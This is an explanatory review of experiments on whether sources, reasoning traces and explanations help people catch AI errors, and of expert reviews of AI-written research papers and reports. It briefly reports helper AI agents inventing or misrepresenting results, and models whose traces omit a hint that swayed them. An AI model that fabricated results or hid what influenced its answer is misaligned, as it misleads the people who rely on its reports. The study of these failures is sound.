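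Some of these omissions may be harmless, since the prompt only asked the model to select an option. The figures for traces are probably too high, because the list included common words such as "source" and "consistent", which a long trace may contain for other reasons. All 12 models showed their full traces, so the study doesn't measure how often a summary would keep a mention of the hint.

Users can still run a version of the hint test themselves, since it needs only the answers. Someone who told the system they hoped the readmissions programme worked could ask again in a new conversation without mentioning that hope, and then in another as a sceptic. Repeating each version a few times would allow for random variation. If the verdict on the 200-patient trial changes with the user's stated hopes, the number of patients wasn't the whole reason for it, whatever the trace or summary contains.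 A stable verdict rules out only that influence. The user can also check how the system treated other trials of similar size, especially those with favourable results.

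## Experiments on whether sources and reasoning help people spot errors

Opening an AI system's sources or reading through its steps helps only if people do it and then notice what is wrong. It takes less effort than asking the same question three times to see whether their own hopes affect the answer, which few people will do. In studies with volunteers, some researchers recorded whether people opened sources, and others gave people wrong answers with different aids for checking them.

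### How often people open the sources

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 961 said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave.

People look less diligent when researchers watch what they do. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine AI systems questions and judge the answers' accuracy, with the option of checking the references. On every system, the students hovered over references less than 25 percent of the time and clicked even less often. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. The students still rated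 most systems above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

This study is very small, and some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in the autumn, may not have seemed worth checking. The click rate may also sound worse than it is, because ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the 12 percent is a share of references, the students opened about one per answer.

Kim and colleagues (2025) had people answer factual questions with an AI system's help. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report that participants in that experiment clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Sources still made participants less likely to accept wrong AI answers, an error called overreliance.

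Sources helped even though few people opened them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the benefit came more from the sources' credibility than from their content, since the researchers had picked accurate, high-quality pages. That could explain why sources made people more confident in their answers. But a link to a respectable site should also make a wrong answer look more credible, so the drop in overreliance probably came more from the minority who clicked and found that the page contradicted the answer. Sources in real products are often worse than these, and a page that repeats the error would not help anyone notice it.

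Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which web pages 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot offered an answer to each question and was wrong on three of the six. Participants could search the web or ask other AI systems, but they still relied too much on the chatbot. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and much less on the answer itself, with some people checking every time and others never checking.

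The people who consulted another AI system were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. This isn't strong evidence for asking a second chatbot, because people chose their own methods and those who asked another AI may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also decided in advance which wrong answers the chatbot would give, so a second system was probably less likely to make the same mistakes than it might be in ordinary use.

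### Evidence on the same page

People open sources far more often when they are easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with two documents that opened on the same page. 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

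The documents' position and the task probably both made a difference. Warren and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they were about to publish the verdicts, and told them that the evidence was reasonably reliable. In an early version of the study, people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the task to make them pay more attention to it. Someone asking a chatbot a passing question has less reason to read the sources.

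Participants also read less when the system gave an explanation. Of those who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who saw one. But the explanations had no detectable effect on how often participants relied on the verdicts. Overall, having the evidence one click away helped participants a good deal, but they still relied on 36 percent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73 percent of the correct ones.

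### Source icons and confidence labels

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults as part of a larger project that included the survey by Warren and colleagues. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong. In one, the chatbot advised watering a snake plant every day, and in another it calculated an acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing. Depending on the group, the screenshot also included source icons, a confidence label, a percentage, or none of these.

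Participants couldn't open the sources or look anything up, so the experiment measured perceptions rather than checking. They rated right answers as only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5). None of the indicators clearly changed the accuracy ratings compared with the others or with no indicator.

The confidence level shown with an answer had a small effect on its accuracy rating. Participants gave answers marked as high confidence an average of 3.77, against 3.62 for those marked as low confidence. That gap is about as large as the one between the ratings of right and wrong answers, although the researchers had assigned the markings without regard to whether an answer was right. A real confidence score may be better calibrated, but readers would respond to a badly calibrated one in much the same way.

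### Full text, passages or an explanation

These studies don't show which kind of aid works best once people look at it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids in an experiment with 162 Americans. Participants reviewed 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about wildlife research, and marked each one correct or incorrect. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

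The researchers had a model write the wrong answers and told it to make them plausible. One article reported that leaving carrion out for predators in Scotland had reduced the rate of attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53 to 22 percent. The false version claimed a 35 percent rise in breeding success and a 70 percent drop in predator sightings.

Each participant had one aid throughout:

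- the full article as a PDF;
- the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, picked by a standard search formula;
- an explanation of the answer written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
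| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Passages and explanations both reduced the time people took to make correct judgements, and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people with explanations accepted 86.5 percent of the answers when only about 70 percent were correct, and they were significantly worse at catching the wrong ones. Someone who compared only speed and overall accuracy would miss this problem and might choose the explanations.

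The size of that problem follows from the figures in the table. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that people reject. Accepting a correct answer counts towards both accuracy and acceptance, so it cancels out when we subtract one from the other:

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance} = 0.3d - 0.3(1-d) = 0.3(2d-1)$$

For the explanation group, the left side is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives a *d* of about 40 percent. The same calculation gives 74 percent for the full-article group and 81 percent for the passages group. People with explanations therefore missed about 60 percent of the errors, and around a fifth of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with about a tenth in the other two groups.

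This is hard to see in overall accuracy because most of the answers were correct. By the same arithmetic, people with explanations accepted about 98 percent of the correct answers, compared with 91 percent for the full article and 84 percent for the passages. If only 10 percent of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at 92 percent against 89 and 84, but it would also have accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as either of the other groups. The best aid therefore depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

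Irons and colleagues relate their result to earlier research on automation, which found that help with gathering information tends to improve people's work, while help with making the decision makes them worse at catching errors. Only the explanations came with a verdict, so participants given only the passages had to decide for themselves.

The experiment was also a particularly hard test of whether explanations help people spot errors. The instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. It was prompted to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a justification presented as an independent check. A model told to look for faults might have helped participants more.

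The passages had their own advantage because the search formula used the words of the answer. A false answer about logging or feral pigs would bring up paragraphs that mentioned neither, and a participant could reject it for that reason alone. Participants who did this would also reject correct answers whose support was elsewhere in the article, which fits this group's lower acceptance rate.

Passages may also be less suitable for complicated answers. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple questions, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with explanations. They also did better than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. A summary often draws on more of an article than three paragraphs contain.

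Irons and colleagues dropped responses from people who opened their aid too rarely. That makes sense for comparing the aids, but the results therefore describe only people who open them, and the click rates suggest that many users don't.

### Reasoning on problems people can't solve

Readers sometimes have only the accompanying reasoning to judge an answer by. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment designed around this situation. It used problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited people who had finished secondary school, so that participants would understand the terms but usually couldn't work out the answer. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

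One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation that argued for the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it. A different model wrote the explanations after the answer was known.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
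| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

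People who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was the same as with two-sided explanations. These results don't support the paper's abstract on traces. It claims that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right from wrong.

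The two aids reached that accuracy in different ways. With traces, people accepted more right answers but no fewer wrong ones. With two-sided explanations, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is better for anyone who worries mainly about errors.

Palod and colleagues also claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in their results false trust was highest with no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer shown on its own. That is plausible, but it means the explanations helped a little.

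Even the more favourable comparisons are uncertain. With about 200 judgements per group, the gain in accuracy from 53.8 to 60.4 percent has a standard error of about five percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. So could the drop in how often people accepted wrong answers when given two-sided explanations. The rise in how often they accepted right answers when given traces is the most believable of these effects, at about twice its standard error. But the paper makes many comparisons, and some are likely to look this large by chance.

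Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83 percent of the one-sided explanations helpful but only 56.5 percent of the traces, even though only the traces came from the process that produced the answer. Participants accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8 percent versus 66.7 percent). A confusing trace may be a useful warning, since models are more likely to produce rambling traces on problems they are getting wrong.

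The modest overall gains fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. Most of these participants couldn't verify a physics derivation, however clearly the model set it out.

### Finding a planted error in the steps

People do better when they can follow the steps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems and lay out its reasoning in six formats. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find it. Leaving out the format with no written-out reasoning, the results were:

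| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller problems, solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the steps | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Steps for the most common of several answers | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

Participants leaned towards the more structured formats, with 48 percent choosing either the plan or the smaller problems. However, participants found the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms with plain steps.

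The gap between preference and performance is easy to overstate. Plain steps lost to the plan by 13 votes to 11, and 16 of the 50 participants said plain steps made errors easiest to detect, more than named any other format. Participants were less perceptive about the smaller problems. Plain steps got the most votes for helping people locate errors and think critically, but produced the most false alarms.

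At most 50 people judged each format, so 95.5 percent must be 21 out of 22, and 90.5 percent must be 19 out of 21. Chance could explain that difference and the difference in false alarms, which is five out of 24 against at most two out of 26. Chance is much less likely to explain why people found so few errors in the plans. The test also differed somewhat between formats, because only the smaller problems and the template had errors planted in the factual questions.

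Lim and colleagues don't establish why plans made errors harder to find. A sensible plan may reassure readers, who then skim the calculation that follows. The plan also takes time to read, though it may contain no errors. Whatever the reason, readers who want to check a solution might do well to ask for the steps without headings or an outline.

### Errors that people miss when they agree

Many research questions, unlike arithmetic problems, leave room for opinion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find flaws in reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the system's reasoning, which was either sound or had one planted flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with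 the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Planted flaw | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice. Since 15.5 percent of people reported an error even when the reasoning was sound, some of the 39.4 percent who reported one when a step was missing probably hadn't noticed the gap, so the true detection rate is probably lower. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice an omission they have to think of what should be there. The answer about the readmissions programme has the same kind of flaw because it leaves out the pandemic.

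Participants may not have seen some of the omissions as flaws. Park and colleagues point out that people often leave out a premise because it is too obvious to mention, and a reader who fills it in automatically won't report an error. The result is still a concern, because omissions were also the most common flaw the researchers found in reasoning that six models had produced without planted errors.

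People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict more than those who caught it, averaging 4.08 against 3.30, and trusted the system more (3.12 against 1.99). The difference in agreement could arise because people stop looking for flaws once they like the answer, or because noticing a flaw gives them a good reason to agree less. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since everyone had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before rating the verdict, and someone who has just reported an error may feel obliged to rate the verdict lower.

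The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. When it used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", 40.5 percent of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 50.4 percent for cautious wording. Park and colleagues say that confident language suppresses error detection. However, the three figures average about 46 percent, close to the average for all four rows of the table (48 percent) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58 percent). The figures therefore seem to include responses to sound reasoning, where reporting an error is a mistake. Confident wording may make people less suspicious in general without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

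### How far the results carry over

In some of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors. Irons and colleagues had a model invent wrong answers, while Lim and colleagues and Park and colleagues altered sound reasoning. Planting errors lets researchers know exactly what people should find, but a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. Palod and colleagues instead used answers that a model had got wrong on its own, as did Warren and colleagues in their fact-checking experiment.

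Errors were also common, with half of the answers wrong in several experiments, so attentive participants would soon have learned to be wary. People may check less carefully after an AI system has been right all week, but sessions of 15 to 30 minutes are too short to show whether they do.

Nearly all the participants were students or members of the public, judging short answers on subjects they had no stake in. Irons and colleagues think that professional data curators might be less willing to accept a model's explanation. Experts also know what a good answer in their field should contain, which should help them notice omissions, though how well specialists judge AI research is a separate question. None of these experiments asked people to work through a long report with dozens of citations.

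*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice AI errors. Its table marks all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining whether people checked and two as examining whether people were sceptical. So when an aid reduces reliance on wrong answers, we often can't tell whether people found the errors or became warier of everything. For example, people given passages in the experiment by Irons and colleagues caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers.

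Even so, experiments with different designs have found that a text arguing for an answer makes people more likely to accept it, even when it is wrong. The experiment by Irons and colleagues is one example. Kim and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. According to Yazan and colleagues, Si and colleagues (2024) found that people checked claims faster with ChatGPT's help than with passages from Wikipedia, and about as accurately overall, but less accurately when ChatGPT was wrong.

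The main exception is the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, where explanations had no detectable effect on reliance. Participants could open the evidence alongside the explanation, and some said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. Explanations may do most of their harm when they replace the evidence, but the experiment didn't test this directly because every participant had access to the evidence.

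People's ratings are a poor guide to which aids help them catch errors. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants rated the explanations 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, the passages 4.3 and the full article 4.1. Ranking the groups by how well they caught errors gives nearly the reverse order. A company that chose features by asking users what they liked could easily pick the one with which users miss the most errors.

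### Aids that look promising

Showing passages from the source next to the claim has the best support so far. People spent over a quarter less time checking with passages than with the full article, and they caught at least as many errors. They also didn't need to follow a link, which few people do. The passages need to come from the source itself, and the full text needs to be available for checking summaries and other answers that draw on several parts of it.

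Two-sided explanations, which set out the case for and against a claim, are promising but less certain. The figures from Palod and colleagues suggest that they help, and Irons and colleagues cite other experiments in which they reduced overreliance without eliminating it. A reader can get something similar by asking the system for the strongest case against its own answer. But if the system argues equally well against right and wrong answers, this will only make the reader less sure of both.

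More specific prompts may help models find omissions. Park and colleagues asked models to find the same planted flaws. The models found 31 percent of the missing steps when asked a general question about errors and 79 percent when the prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, while false alarms stayed at 20 percent. A prompt that asked only about omissions raised detection to 90 percent, but false alarms rose to 50 percent. A reader could treat the output as a list of things to consider, since dismissing a bad suggestion takes much less effort than thinking of an omission, such as the pandemic, unprompted.

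General warnings that AI can make mistakes do little, according to Blanchard and colleagues. In one study they reviewed, such a warning made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. But in another, by Cabrera and colleagues, people who were told where a particular system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three different kinds of task. For a research assistant, a specific warning might be that its links almost always open but the cited pages often don't contain the exact figures.

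## Expert reviews of AI research work

The participants in those experiments judged short answers, mostly on subjects they knew little about. In a few other studies, specialists judged whole papers and reports by AI systems, including whether the conclusions followed from the evidence. These studies are small and the researchers picked the cases, so they are weak evidence of how often AI research goes wrong. They are more useful for showing which faults remain when the sources are real and the code runs.

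### Two papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. They handled all the engineering, apart from one software bug that the researchers had to fix, and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6.

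The paper that scored 1 was about how to detect a loss of accuracy on new data in a type of AI model that makes predictions from tabular data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, accepted the results because he knew from experience that those signals don't work. He rejected the conclusion as a "proof by example" fallacy.

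Nguyen also objected to the alarm that the paper recommended instead. As far as he could tell, it was either an existing method or part of another one, and the main text and appendix described it differently. It beat rival methods on artificial changes to the data. On real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5, and the paper didn't compare it with the rival methods on those changes.

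The other paper examined whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by adjusting its weights. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute thought the agent had hand-picked its five main traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful". The agent measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this measure could make the control look better than it was. Africa also wanted a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, to show how much any training changes the results.

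Opening the cited papers would have revealed little of this. A reader who studied them closely might have noticed how much the recommended alarm resembled earlier work, but Nguyen already knew that work. Checking citations also can't reveal missing references. The agents' papers had 36 and 16 references, while the original papers had 69 and 52.

The code would have helped somewhat more. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result in the reviewed papers, but running it would only have confirmed the numbers. Someone who read the code could have found out which version of the alarm the agent had used and compared the agent's rewrite of a rival method with the public original, a comparison Nguyen asked for.

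The logs show why the evidence was so thin. One agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. The other had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The logs also contain five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent caught all five, so there was no sign of them in the finished papers.

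The paper's worst fault was visible to anyone who compared its headline claim with its experiments. An audit that matched each sentence to a source could have passed most of the paper without making that comparison. Another AI agent, given only the finished paper, made the comparison and objected that six failed signals don't prove that every signal would fail. It also questioned the hand-picked traits and the word lists.

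These AI self-reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but they listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Nguyen praised the paper he reviewed for its honesty about its limitations and still gave it the lowest score, so a paper's long list of caveats is weak evidence that its conclusion is sound. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the harsher AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

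Nguyen and Africa knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way. Africa complained, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That complaint is about how the paper differs from his own approach, whereas the objection to the word lists would be valid from any reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews in full, so readers can separate the two kinds of complaint. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

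They repeated the question about the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw many of the same failures, though that agent did find and use a real dataset. The failures may therefore not be specific to one model, but the evidence covers only two research questions.

### Ratings of Kosmos, statement by statement

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers. Every statement in its reports links to a paper or to the code behind it, which should make the reports unusually easy to check. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists rate 102 statements from three reports. The paper gives percentages, from which the counts below follow:

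| Type of statement | Rated accurate | Count | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | Analysed the same data themselves |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | Searched for support in published papers |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | Judged whether it followed from the report's findings |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | |

The experts didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and they were told not to open the links. Their ratings therefore measure whether the statements were right, which is a harder test than whether the links support them. In one case, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice. An expert who repeated the analysis found only a weak correlation that could be due to chance. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice.

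For synthesis statements, the experts had to assume that the findings were correct and judge only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from them. The 57.9 percent therefore roughly measures how often the conclusions followed from the findings. One statement that failed was based on a finding that certain fats made up 31.0 percent of a class of brain fats in cooled mice and 30.0 percent in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation that could protect cell membranes in the cold. The expert doubted that such a small difference mattered, especially since untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6 percent. A careful reader could have raised the same doubt from the numbers in the report.

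Because the experts took the findings as given, a synthesis that passed could still be false. If a synthesis depends on one data analysis, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that the finding is right and the inference follows is

$$0.855 \times 0.579 \approx 0.50$$

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could be from about 36 to 77 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between synthesis and the other two types, but the experts' instructions also differed by statement type. For example, experts could mark a literature statement as supported if some parts were ambiguous, as long as no part was obviously wrong.

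The experts knew they were rating an AI system for its developer. They could at first answer "unsure", but the team reviewed those answers, clarified badly worded statements, and asked for a definite verdict. Mitchener and colleagues don't report the number of experts, how long they took or how often two experts agreed. They acknowledge that the ratings don't cover whether Kosmos chose the most useful analyses to run, and that experts need a lot of time to find its valuable discoveries. A typical report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. At 79.4 percent accuracy, about five of the claims behind each discovery would be wrong without the reader knowing which.

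Researchers in radiation biology have since tested three Kosmos discoveries in their own field. One was well supported, one was plausible but uncertain, and one was false. In the uncertain case, Kosmos had proposed using a set of 12 genes to predict patients' outcomes, but the size of the effect wasn't unusual compared with a suitable baseline.

The product has also changed, so the 2025 ratings may not describe the current version. Edison Scientific now refers to "legacy Kosmos", which sent each task to a specialised agent, and says that models in 2026 write code well enough to do without hand-made tools. Its *Benchmarks* page lists newer tests of AI systems on biology research, including one at the scale of a whole study. Drug companies have started to adopt Kosmos, though this doesn't show that the synthesis has become more reliable. Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific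 to train AI through drug discovery* reports one agreement from May 2026, and Edison Scientific has announced another with Pfizer.

### Missing evidence and weak analysis in medical reports

A medical report can fail by citing a wrong reference, leaving out important evidence or analysing the evidence badly. If an expert gives the report only a single overall grade, the reader can't tell which of these happened.

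In early 2025, Ong and colleagues had four AI tools, including the deep research modes of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, write a review article on their own field, oculomics, the study of what the eye reveals about the health of the rest of the body. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, they report that the tools didn't consistently include the papers the researchers considered most important. To address this, they added a list of essential papers to the prompt, which someone new to the field couldn't have done.

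According to the overview *Deep Research Agents*, OpenAI's draft was so readable that non-experts could hardly tell it from a human review. Those readers would have had little reason to suspect that it omitted a landmark paper. However, Ong and colleagues prompted the tools themselves and assessed drafts on a single topic, so they offer an informed opinion about a few examples, not a blind comparison.

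*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) uses a much larger sample. It compares more than 3,000 of the short answers that Google shows above its search results with physicians' checklists of what a good answer should contain. The answers earned 54.2 percent of the points for accuracy but only 21.6 percent of those for completeness. Missing content also accounted for 89 percent of the lost accuracy points, and wrong statements for the other 11 percent. Some of the omissions are probably due to length, since a short summary has to leave things out. They would be harder to justify in a deep research report.

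Answers that were better grounded in their sources did not score detectably higher or lower for accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01). The 320 answers that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. This makes sense if answers lost most of their points for omissions, because a citation can support only what the answer contains.

Weak analysis is harder to count. *DEER* (2025), a test of deep research reports in several fields, gave the reports low scores on most measures of analytical soundness. They did particularly badly on scope, often failing to explain what they covered, left out and assumed. As in the citation audits, model judges produced these scores. With expert guidance, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, which is high enough to trust a broad pattern but not an individual report's grade.

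Expert reviews are more informative when they rate different qualities separately, because a report can do well on one and badly on another. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), nine clinicians rated 669 reports on genetic cases without knowing which of three AI systems had written each one. They rated the accuracy of the citations separately from whether they could accept the conclusion. In *DeepER-Med* (2026), the expert who had written each medical question separately rated the accuracy of the answer, the quality of the analysis and the relevance of the references. The developers put all the answers into a common template to hide their origin. This makes the comparison fairer, but the template followed the format of their own system, which may have favoured its answers.

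### How far experts agree

Measuring agreement between experts requires at least two of them to judge the same work. No two of the nine clinicians rated the same report, so nobody can tell whether a low rating came from a bad report or a strict clinician. Comparisons between the three systems are safer, since the same clinician rated all three reports on a case. Kirgis and colleagues published one review per paper, so they can't measure agreement either. They write that this kind of review takes days, which is one reason they covered only two papers.

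In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees to measure how often they agreed. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. At that rate, two submissions picked at random would both be rejected about 56 percent of the time (0.75²), even if people had written them.

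Two rejections alone are weak evidence about how often AI agents produce publishable research. They rule out only a success rate above about 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The very low scores and the specific objections are more informative, because anyone who knows the subject can check whether a conclusion went beyond its experiments.

Hiding the author's identity removes one source of bias, but it doesn't make reviewers more careful. A conference reviewer may spend only a few hours on a paper, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. Blind review can also mislead if a developer submits many AI-written papers and reports only the accepted ones.

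Experts may also find it hard to tell AI writing from human writing. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) showed five pairs of case reports to each of 32 clinicians with at least five years' experience of reviewing such reports. In each pair, an AI system had written one report and doctors had published the other. Most clinicians identified the AI report in three pairs or fewer, which the researchers take to mean that they couldn't do so consistently.

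That is a demanding standard for so few pairs. A clinician who could spot the AI report 60 percent of the time would still get three or fewer right in about two thirds of such tests. The clinicians may therefore have had some ability to spot the AI reports, and the test didn't measure whether they could tell a sound report from an unsound one.

Some research claims can be tested without relying on anyone's opinion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for judging AI systems by what they discover before the evidence is available. It gives the example of CASP, a long-running contest in which researchers predict the shapes of proteins before the measured structures are released. A convincing explanation earns no credit in CASP if the predicted shape is wrong. Someone could test Kosmos's claim about membranes in a similar way by cooling a new group of mice and measuring whether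 their membranes held up better, but that would take far longer than reading the report.
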